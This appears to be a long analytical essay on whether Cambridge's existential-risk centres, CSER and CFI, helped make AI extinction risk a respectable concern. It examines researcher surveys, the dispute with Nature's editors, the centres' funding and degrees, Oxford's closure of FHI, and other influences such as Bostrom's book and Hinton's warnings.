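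AI researchers changed their minds much more about timing. In 2016, their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By December 2024, the date had moved to 2042. But respondents to the latest survey gave 2098 as the date for an even chance that machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. These answers are poor forecasts because they depend so heavily on the wording of the question.

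The extinction answers have a similar problem. In 2023 the median answer to the version about losing control was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general version, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The answers were inconsistent only at the group level, because different people answered the two versions. Grace also mentions research by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and had to answer in the form "1 in X". She doubts that the effect would hold widely.

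### Who answered

The response rate has fallen in every round, and nine in ten researchers did not answer in the last one. If people who worry about AI are more willing to take part, the results overstate the profession's concern.

Grace gives good reasons to think this bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit over a question about extinction. Most importantly, people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't be the reason for that figure.

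Grace is defending her own survey here, and she attended the Puerto Rico conference. But a truly self-selected group answered quite differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent.

About 760 respondents in the last round gave the danger a chance of at least 10 per cent. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, those 760 would be nearly 4 per cent of the 19,874 addresses. That would be a small minority, but hundreds of published AI researchers is many more than a "fringe topic" with a very small community would have had.

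The last round probably also missed people at the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Some of them are more worried than the median respondent. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports interviews with Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that recorded the interviews, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He can't speak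 for all of them, and the AI Impacts data, collected in December 2024, were too old to test his claim.

### A possible danger, but seldom the main worry

Researchers can take a risk seriously without putting it first. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, so it is weaker evidence than Grace's. The two surveys don't conflict, because a person may think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster in 2060 and still spend more time worrying about next year's elections.

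Respondents also disagreed about whether to slow AI development, although 72 per cent in the 2024 round wanted more research on AI safety. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

Later studies use looser definitions of disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a bad financial crash would easily cause a loss that large. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, a sample too small to add much evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează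 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly two-thirds of them found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

### Whether Cambridge changed their minds

None of these surveys included a question about what had changed respondents' minds. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines, but not where they had come across the arguments, or whether a colleague, a book or a new AI system had persuaded them. Such a question would be easy to add, and the answers would be the most direct evidence available about Cambridge's influence on AI researchers.

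The timing does not suggest that Cambridge had a large effect. The survey series began in 2016, four years after CSER's announcement, so it can't show what AI researchers thought before then. Between 2016 and 2023, while CSER and CFI were holding meetings, hiring people and publishing, the median on the question about extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 per cent. Cambridge may still have had an effect that the surveys would miss, either because it came before 2016 or because it changed how freely people talked about a worry they already had.

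Grace's invitations for the 2022 survey also provide very weak evidence about the effect of university prestige. She tried several combinations of affiliations, including Oxford, FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. Invitations that mentioned only Oxford did especially well, while those that mentioned Oxford and FHI together did especially badly. Grace thinks the differences were noise, and she is probably right, because she sent only small batches and changed other things at the same time. If the differences were real, they could mean that AI researchers respect a famous university less when it is associated with existential risk. A proper version of this experiment, with Cambridge and CSER, would be easy to run.

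### *Nature* and the burden of proof

Journal editors decide which claims reach other scientists with a mark of approval, and officials who have no time to read the research may still notice what *Nature*'s editors think of it. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

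Price and Connelly (2023) replied that July with *Nature and the Machines*. Connelly was by then CSER's director. They objected first that people can worry about present and future dangers together, as CFI had tried to do since it opened. Their more serious objection was that anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs very strong evidence that it is negligible, which they concluded from the argument about false negatives. Several leading AI scientists had warned of the danger, and *Nature*'s editors had no comparable body of expertise on the other side. Price and Connelly called the dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible".

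Price and Connelly compared it with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA at least had people whose job was to assess such warnings. No institution had that job for AI yet, so Price and Connelly thought the responsibility fell on influential bodies such as *Nature*.

The *Challenger* comparison helps their case less than they suggest. The engineers had designed the part and were discussing a launch the next morning, whereas AI scientists were disagreeing about machines that did not exist. Price acknowledged in the October version of his argument that there were major figures on both sides. He replied that the disagreement favours caution, since only the sceptics have to be nearly certain.

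It is also unclear how certain we should be that AI is safe. Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. But flights are much alike and millions have been recorded, while nobody knows whether the equivalent of one flight for AI would be a new system, a year of use, or the whole future of the technology. If it is the whole future, the 5 per cent median in AI Impacts' surveys is 500,000 times too high, and no reasonable adjustment to the standard would make it acceptable.

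*Nature*'s editors could grant that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still object to how much people talk about it, which would be a better answer than denying the risk. Ministers have limited time and journals have limited pages, so attention to a hypothetical superintelligence takes attention away from problems such as a welfare system that wrongly cuts off somebody's benefits. The burden-of-proof argument justifies having somebody study the danger, but it doesn't establish how much public attention the danger should get, or that more headlines about extinction would make extinction any less likely.

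Price and Connelly's remark about worrying over two things at once doesn't really answer this objection. By October Price had conceded that "finite time and money" force choices, and argued for a joined-up approach that would avoid wasteful specialisation. He drew on a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both in Cambridge, which pointed out that decisions about a technology now can limit the choices available later. If that is right, rules for today's systems might help to control tomorrow's. The argument is sensible, but *Nature*'s editors could also use it to say that if work on present harms reduces future ones, there is less need to talk about doomsday.

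Neither side offered much evidence on whether talk of existential risk displaces other concerns. Existential risk took up less than 3 per cent of the AI news articles that Allaham and colleagues could read, and AI researchers worry more about misinformation, so it was hardly crowding present harms out of newspapers or researchers' minds. It might still have drawn government attention away from them. Price and Connelly began their reply by noting that existential risk had recently come up at the White House and Downing Street, where *Nature*'s editors might have feared it would displace other concerns.

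*Nature* printed a letter from Price and Connelly, "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well", on 3 October 2023. This was a small success, since journals often print letters from critics. Eleven years after Cambridge announced the centre, its director and one of its founders were still asking *Nature* not to dismiss the subject.

### Other journals

Other editors had been more welcoming. The 2019 article by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a specialist journal from the same publisher as *Nature*. It came from Cambridge and argued for bridging the gap between near-term and long-term concerns. In 2024 *Science*, *Nature*'s chief rival, published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. This paper dealt directly with extreme risks. Most of its authors were computer scientists,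 including Russell, and its authority came mainly from people who work on AI.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published AI Impacts' 2016 survey and later its 2023 survey. This was limited approval from within the AI profession, since reviewers had to accept that a survey of the respondents' opinions was sound research but did not have to agree with them about extinction.

Journals also have less control over AI than over most sciences. AI Impacts notes that most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and the 2023 survey was available for more than a year before the journal published it. *Nature*'s opinion of AI risk may therefore matter a good deal to a minister or a biologist but much less to the people who build AI systems.

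## What the University of Cambridge itself committed

Connelly answered *Nature* as the director of a Cambridge centre, but an American non-profit's money had made his job possible. Lending its name to an idea costs a university almost nothing, whereas spending its own money on the idea, or creating a post that will outlast its holder, leaves less for other subjects. Cambridge began by lending its name to existential risk and has since added degrees and teaching posts, but outsiders paid for most of the research.

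### Publicity, rooms and time

The University publicised the subject in 2012, before it had given CSER anything else, and it still does so. When it opened the Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023, it quoted its Vice-Chancellor, Deborah Prentice, as saying that Cambridge was "rising to this challenge" of keeping technology from overwhelming human needs. Her support means slightly more than a press officer's, because she would be embarrassed if the institute lost credibility, but it doesn't fund any salaries. The BBC covered the opening in *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*. In May 2026, a University news story about CSER's new director promoted an open course on nuclear weapons that the University had helped to launch.

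The University of Cambridge's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* is the fullest public account of what the centres received. The Faculty of Philosophy and the Department of History and Philosophy of Science wrote it for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research. CSER's first staff worked from 2014 in "incubator space" at CRASSH. In 2016 CSER and CFI moved into the David Attenborough Building as the first occupants of an area for new research groups. In 2018 they took over two floors of a building in central Cambridge, with room for more than 40 people. Charitable grants in Britain seldom cover the full cost of space and administration, so the University probably paid some of these costs.

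The University also let permanent staff spend time on the centres. Price held a University chair while he led both projects, though the Faculty used grants to "buy out" some of its staff's time, meaning that an outside funder paid for someone else to do their teaching. He retired from the chair in 2020 and stayed on to lead CFI. The Faculty then gave the chair to Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science with an interest in medicine. Cambridge had never tied the chair to existential risk, so Price's successor did not have to work on the subject.

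Price's colleagues had adopted the project early, however. In the previous REF, in 2014, the Faculty named developing CSER as one of its four research goals, when the centre was only just acquiring staff. This required very little of the Faculty, but it put the Faculty's name to the plan as well as Price's.

### Who paid for the researchers

The University's figures, which run to about 2020, show how much the centres depended on outside money.

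| Source | Amount | Period | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | £1.8 million | 2015–20 | CSER |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | £1.3 million | 2020–23 | CSER |
| Isaac Newton Trust | £669,000 | 2018–23 | CSER |
| Philanthropic donations | £4.8 million | To about 2020 | CSER |
| Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | 2016–26 | CFI |
| Other research funding | About £2 million | To about 2020 | CFI |

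These sums come to about £20.6 million. The Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, gave about 3 per cent of the total, and this is the closest thing on the list to the University's own money. Almost half came from the Leverhulme Trust for CFI, which studies much more than AI risk.

Hosting the centres was therefore a good bargain. Cambridge accepted £20 million for the two new centres, while the whole of its large and successful Department of History and Philosophy of Science reported £12.4 million of research income between 2014 and 2020. Accepting the money shows that the university was willing to be associated with the centres' subjects, but not that it would pay for them itself.

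Most researchers at CSER and CFI had either fixed-term jobs or open-ended ones "subject to funding", which can end when the grant does. The University of Cambridge described the centres' recruitment as "necessarily adventitious", because they hired wherever they could find money. By then CSER had almost 20 researchers, which made it a serious research group by the standards of a philosophy faculty. But it could have disappeared within a few years if its funders had lost interest.

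Short contracts are hard on researchers whose field barely exists elsewhere. A biologist who spends three years studying human extinction at CSER will probably have to look for her next job in biology, so the centres encouraged junior researchers to publish in their home disciplines' best journals and get teaching experience there. The University hoped that some would take the centres' "message" back to those disciplines. It gave two examples of people who had moved to tenure-track jobs: Adrian Currie, from CSER to Exeter, and Karina Vold, from CFI to Toronto. If ideas spread mainly through university hiring, as they often did in Morgan and colleagues' study of computer science, two appointments are a slow start. Several others, including Shahar Avin and SJ Beard at CSER, won promotion within the centres on new grants.

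### The directorship

CSER's directorship has been no more secure than its other jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director before Connelly, according to *New CSER Director*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), a summary of a $1 million grant, says the institute's support let CSER fund the directorship for five years, and that CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director, or one "of this caliber". So eleven years after Cambridge announced the centre, CSER still depended on another of Tallinn's organisations for its director's salary.

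Connelly left after about a year and a half of the five years to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk offered his successor a one-year contract, which could be part-time or a secondment from another employer. The year was meant to allow time to argue for a permanent directorship, which would depend on the success of a new master's degree. The new director would also lead efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", which suggests that the Centre's future there was not assured.

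Sonja Amadae became CSER's director in March 2025 and still held the post in June 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as a political scientist with tenure at the University of Helsinki, so she seems to have job security in Finland.

Adams, CFI's new executive director, also has a role elsewhere. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* lists her as a research professor at CFI as well, and as the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance.

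### Degrees

Teaching a degree commits a university to a subject more firmly than a research grant does, because the university must first approve a syllabus, find teachers and promise students that the course will last until they are due to finish.

CFI started first, with a master's degree in AI ethics and society that the University of Cambridge called the UK's first in the ethics of AI. By November 2023 the course was entering its fourth year, with students from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. CFI had also just launched a one-year master's degree (MPhil) in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. These courses show that the University accepts the ethics of AI as a subject, but that subject is much less controversial than AI risk. People who dismiss talk of extinction may still want to study bias in loan decisions.

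CSER's own degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, is better evidence. It explicitly covers catastrophic and existential risk, and CSER planned the first intake for October 2025. The University of Cambridge says one of the course's aims is to teach students "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in research on extreme risks, so the course has incorporated some of the criticism of the field's methods. Applications for the 2027 intake opened on 9 September 2026.

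The University of Cambridge opened applications for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience on the same day, also for entry in October 2027. This could eventually matter more than the master's degree. CSER had no doctoral programme of its own when it began, although some students in other departments took part in its work. With the new PhD, it can train people to apply for academic jobs elsewhere as specialists in global risk, rather than as philosophers or ecologists with an unusual interest. The first students will probably not finish until about 2030.

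However, student fees offset at least part of the cost of a master's degree. Cambridge made the permanent directorship conditional on the MPhil's success, which suggests that it wanted to see demand, and perhaps income, before it committed itself.

### Academic posts and core funding

The degrees have brought teaching posts. In early 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised an additional post at CSER, to start by September. The assistant professor would design and teach parts of what the University called its "popular" MPhil, supervise its students and do research. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* already lists Charlotte Hammer, who specialises in health security, as an assistant professor in the same subject.

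The assistant professorship was a fixed-term job with funds for three years in the first instance, although its title suggests the start of a permanent academic career. *People*, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff list from 2026, includes other senior-sounding titles. Avin, who has worked at CSER since September 2015, is an assistant research professor. At CFI, Claire Benn is an associate professor who directs an MPhil, and Lucius Caviola is a University assistant professor. The centres therefore have academic ranks above the postdoctoral researchers they started with, but the titles don't establish who pays the salaries or how long the jobs will last.

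At least one job at the Institute was permanent. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised a permanent post, *Institute Manager* (2026), at £47,389 to £59,966 a year, to run the Institute's administration and its budget of about £6 million a year. A university usually hires a permanent manager only for something it expects to keep. But the budget covers all three of the Institute's centres, and the figure doesn't show how much of the money is Cambridge's own.

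Core funding would be the strongest commitment, since it pays for a centre even when its grant applications fail. CSER and CFI show no public sign of ever having had much of it. The University said in the REF document that the centres relied on grants and donations. The permanent manager, the teaching posts and the degrees suggest that this has begun to change, probably because teaching can support a budget that does not depend on donors.

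Cambridge has so far not offered existential risk a full department. CSER and CFI have instead become parts of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which describes itself as a "useful umbrella structure". By contrast, in December 2024 the university's General Board, which oversees academic policy, proposed replacing another interdisciplinary institute, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, with a department that would expand on its work (*Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department*, Cambridge University Reporter, 2024). The comparison is a little unfair because public policy is a larger and safer subject.

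### The 2021 research assessment

Universities have a strong interest in how they do in the REF. Panels of academics grade each department's publications, research environment and effects outside universities, and the grades help determine how much public money it gets. A department submits a few case studies to show its outside effects.

The Cambridge philosophers and historians of science entered six. Two of them featured CSER and CFI prominently, one about AI governance and the other titled *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*. The departments had plenty of alternatives, including work on medical screening, AIDS and sexual consent. Anyone there who thought existential risk was an embarrassment had good reason to argue for something else, because both departments would have lost money and standing if the work had been graded poorly.

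The choice is therefore better evidence of acceptance than a press release. It isn't conclusive, because a department picks research whose effects it can document, and that may not be the research it most admires. Most philosophy has no provable effect on any government. The centres were unusually suitable because, in the University's words, they were "designed from the ground up to tackle practical challenges".

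The claims in the case study are less reliable evidence than Cambridge's decision to submit it. Cambridge wrote them to win a high grade, chose which evidence to include, and had no reason to mention anything CSER had failed to change.

| What CSER is supposed to have caused | Evidence the University cited |
|---|---|
| The creation of a UK parliamentary group on future generations | A statement from the group's coordinator |
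| A draft Future Generations Bill | A statement from John Bird, the member of the House of Lords who led it |
| OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some results | A statement from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI technologists |
| The Finnish government's decision to commission a report on existential risk | A statement from a professor at Tampere University |
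| Part of the thinking behind the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment | The encyclical |

The claim about the parliamentary group is the most believable. Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, and her co-authors recommended such a group in a 2018 paper. CSER researchers then set it up with members of both Houses of Parliament and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group very likely would not have existed without CSER. But it can't make laws, and drafting a bill is much easier than getting Parliament to pass it.

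The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. The University wrote that the company had followed "the CSER recommendation", from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. CSER wrote that report jointly with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which lists it among its own key papers. The University supported the claim with a statement from someone at an organisation other than OpenAI.

The University of Cambridge wrote that research by "CSER philosophers" had made possible every effect in the case study, which is a real stretch for the encyclical. Dasgupta, who chaired CSER, did co-organise a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and urge the Pope to speak about climate change. But he is an economist who had been at Cambridge since 1992, and CSER had hardly any staff at the time. The Vatican would very likely have wanted his advice even if nobody had proposed the centre.

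The departments were just as generous about the centres' academic standing, ranking both "among the leading centres in the world". They called CSER "arguably the world's leading centre" for extreme technological risk and said it was now bigger than "the main rival for the title", FHI. The field was small, so a centre could be among the leaders without outranking many others, and FHI's work had far more citations. Even so, the founders had hoped in 2012 to benefit from Cambridge's reputation, and by 2021 two Cambridge departments were using CSER and CFI to improve their own. They called the centres international "brands" that attracted collaborators and money.

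The assessors gave the top grade to 85 per cent of the submission's research environment and to four of its six case studies, according to *Success in REF 2021*, from Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. The department didn't specify which four. To illustrate the breadth of its influence, it cited computer games, AI regulation, civil partnerships and wellbeing, but not existential risk. The centres did the submission no obvious harm and may have helped it, but these results don't show what the panel thought of CSER.

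### Oxford's different decision

The University of Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. FHI was older than CSER and had more influence on the field, so good work and a famous university's name were not enough to keep such a centre open.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its parent Faculty of Philosophy. From 2020, the Faculty barred the institute from fundraising or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes Sandberg, who wrote the institute's final report, on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*.

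Sandberg put only part of the blame on the Faculty. In the report's discussion of why FHI had failed, he wrote that misunderstandings multiply when two communities think and communicate too differently, and admitted that FHI had made several serious missteps.

Oxford gave no reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its statement to Daily Nous, reproduced in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Oxford expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue working on the subject. The detailed explanations therefore all come from people who had lost their institute. *Cherwell*'s headline suggests another possible reason, that FHI had become an embarrassment, but the freeze began four years before the closure, and Oxford has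 not said whether reputation was a factor.

Cambridge's structure may well have protected CSER from something similar. A single faculty could stop FHI from hiring, whereas CSER developed within CRASSH, which exists to support research across disciplines, and two departments had a stake in it. If one had opposed the centre, the other could have defended it. CSER's work also helped those departments in the REF and brought them grants, which gave people who didn't care about human extinction a reason to keep the centre.

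FHI also tried to shield its researchers from normal academic pressures so that they could think more freely, while the Cambridge centres told junior researchers to publish in mainstream journals, teach and keep up with their own disciplines. The field's most-cited books and papers suggest that Bostrom's approach produced more original work, but a university finds it easier to keep a centre that works like the rest of the university.

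Two cases can't establish that structure made the difference. The people involved also differed, and Price, as a professor in the Faculty of Philosophy, was well placed to help resolve disagreements with it. CSER has survived for six years since he gave up his chair, which is some evidence that it didn't depend on him. But FHI, which began in 2005 with a three-year plan, lasted 19 years, longer than CSER has so far.

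The Cambridge centres are also now in a position closer to FHI's old one. The School of Arts and Humanities handles their recruitment, and the Institute's manager reports to the School. The Institute has its own degrees and three centres, so it would be harder to close than FHI was. But the School would not have to persuade two departments if it wanted to stop CSER from hiring.

There was no sign of that in 2026. CSER was recruiting an assistant professor and CFI had a new executive director. However, CFI's Leverhulme grant, by far the largest either centre has received, was due to end that year.

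## What else made AI risk respectable

CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. By then Bostrom had published a bestseller about AI risk, Hawking and Musk had warned the public about it, and leading AI researchers had met in Puerto Rico to discuss it. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reports that CSER had one researcher that September and eight by the following August. If Cambridge did much to change opinion before then, it did so through its name, its founders and its advisers, and most of those people had other ways of getting attention.

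### Oxford and California before 2014

Oxford's name did not bring FHI much money at first. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders prefer subjects that already have prestige, and FHI's had none. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, the institute began with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford. In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. They worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, and sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills.

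AI became a main subject almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew into the whole project. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, the year in which Price met Tallinn. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, gave a talk, and attendees read an early draft of Bostrom's book. In September 2013 Russell gave the keynote address at another FHI conference in Oxford. Some AI researchers still doubted that AI safety involved any real science, so FHI's staff began to take part in AI conferences and publish there.

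The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, had started even earlier and outside any university. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI, but from 2005 it worked on the dangers instead. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* names MIRI and FHI as the field's pioneers and credits them with most of its influential early articles. The chapter dates FHI's founding two years too early and Bostrom's book one year too early, so it is a better source for the origin of the ideas than for dates.

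MIRI had industry contacts as well as ideas. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind's founders had therefore heard about AI risk before CSER existed, and from a man with no academic post. Yudkowsky gained some academic standing by writing with Bostrom, who was at Oxford. Bostrom's reputation helped bring Yudkowsky's ideas into universities, much as the Cambridge founders hoped their reputations would do for Tallinn's ideas.

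### The warnings of 2014

In May 2014 *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at MIT. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp's character becomes a superintelligent machine, to argue that it would be a mistake to dismiss such machines as science fiction. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They compared its arrival to that of aliens who had sent a message saying they would come in a few decades, for which people would presumably prepare.

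Four scientists used a film to get a serious argument into a national newspaper, eighteen months after journalists had used one to make fun of CSER. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the subject outside a few non-profit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a *New York Times* bestseller. It gave readers a book-length argument to accept or dispute, which neither a newspaper article nor a new centre could do. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Musk praised the book publicly and said that year that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

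Leaders of the AI profession noticed the change at once. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), then the AAAI's president and a former president, wrote that January in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that discussion of AI had "jumped into the public eye" over the past year, and mentioned several luminaries who had spoken about a threat to humanity. Later that year, in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in a leading computing journal, they argued that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if they judge the risks "very small and far in the future", as quoted in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*.

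That is close to Price's argument from false negatives. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted the case for research without accepting that disaster was likely, and the CSER founders had asked scientists for nothing more. But nothing suggests that they got the argument from Cambridge.

### Research money and better AI

FLI made its first research grants in 2015, mostly with Musk's money. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million of the grant money. The grants helped in a different way from a famous name, because a computer scientist with a grant could work on AI safety in her own department, under her university's name.

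FHI received about £4.4 million from its main funding sources between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although the hiring freeze left much of the second grant unspent. Sandberg links this growth in funding to the success of *Superintelligence*.

Some of the research was also useful to AI companies. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. According to Ough, every major language model now depends on this method. Engineers who use it in their products have a good reason to respect the safety researchers behind it, even if they don't care about human extinction.

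Advances in AI probably did more than any of this. At Tallinn's Cambridge lecture in 2012, a sceptic could object that Siri and chess programs were poor evidence that machines would match human ability. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer on almost any subject. This made the objection much harder to defend, though it didn't prove that such systems would escape control. Campos and Schiff date the movement's shift from niche to mainstream to the 2020s, after generative AI became popular.

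Much of the other causes' influence also depended on progress in AI. If AI had stalled in 2015, Bostrom's book would have been easier to forget, and donors would have had less reason to keep giving. But progress alone might not have been enough, because somebody had to connect more capable systems with the possibility of losing control of them. By 2022, Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and people at Cambridge had been making that connection for years.

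### Warnings from the people who build AI

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had made much of modern AI possible, left Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio was also warning of catastrophe, but LeCun thought the fears misplaced.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was explicitly about extinction, unlike the 2015 open letter.

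Hinton had an authority on this subject that Rees and Price lacked, and he was criticising the results of his own life's work. The company heads are harder to assess because they knew their systems well, but critics suspected them of advertising their power. By 2026 warnings also came from less senior staff, including Hubinger at Anthropic, Coxon after he resigned from the company, and the 1,300 employees who signed the July letter. Journalists who can quote these people have little need of a Cambridge philosopher to make AI risk sound serious.

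### The same people on several boards

Cambridge is hard to compare with these other causes because some of the same people were behind them. On 6 May 2014 the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy pointed out that three of the four people who wrote the article in *The Independent* sat on CSER's advisory board. CSER presented the article as the work of "CSER advisors", while the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) told its readers that the article cited FHI's work. Both descriptions have some basis, but adding up the two institutes' influence from their own publicity would count the article twice.

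FLI had much the same supporters as CSER. LittleSis, a crowd-sourced database of connections between powerful people, lists Tegmark, Tallinn, Hawking, Russell, Bostrom, Musk and the geneticist George Church among the people involved with FLI. All seven also founded or advised CSER.

| CSER adviser | Part in the rise of AI risk | Why people would have listened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking | Warned the public in 2014 | World-famous physicist |
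| Russell | Co-wrote the 2014 article; served on the Puerto Rico committee | Co-author of the standard AI textbook |
| Tegmark | Co-wrote the 2014 article; helped run FLI | MIT physicist and popular author |
| Bostrom | Wrote *Superintelligence* | Director of FHI |
| Musk | Warned the public in 2014; paid for research | Head of Tesla and SpaceX |

CSER deserves credit for the 2014 article only if it suggested the piece, brought the authors together, helped to write it or persuaded one of them that the danger was real. It may have done one of these things, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The authors' names on CSER's list of advisers show only that they were willing to be associated with the centre.

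CSER collected its advisers' answers to a question about thinking machines from the website Edge. Russell wrote about the difficulty of making a machine's values match people's. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, described the dramatic progress AI researchers still had to make before a machine could match the general abilities of a small child. Crediting CSER with Russell's warning because he was an adviser would mean also crediting it with Gopnik's reasons for doubt.

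Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that the founders had "deliberately" chosen extremely well-respected people as advisers to counter any impression of flakiness. Russell also had a practical job on the board. According to CSER's announcement of his appointment, he was to advise its researchers on how to develop advanced AI safely.

CSER also owed part of its existence to Oxford's FHI and to MIRI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator when he helped to set up CSER, and Sandberg calls the two centres sibling institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013) that MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave advice and offered the help of some MIRI volunteers. If CSER did make AI risk more respectable, FHI and MIRI deserve some of the credit.

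But FHI's people must have thought that Cambridge would add something, because they spent time on establishing CSER even though they already had an Oxford institute. In 2013 they regarded this as one of their highest priorities, partly for the "reputational boost" that a high-profile Cambridge centre would give the field. This is the best sign that informed people expected the founders' plan to work, though it isn't evidence that it did.

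### When opinion changed

If Cambridge was the main cause, the subject's standing should have risen soon after November 2012. The press covered CSER heavily that month, but much of the coverage was mocking. Dietterich and Horvitz placed the jump in 2014, and Campos and Schiff placed the move into the mainstream in the 2020s. News coverage of AI had been rising since 2009, and no study has found a turning point at CSER's launch.

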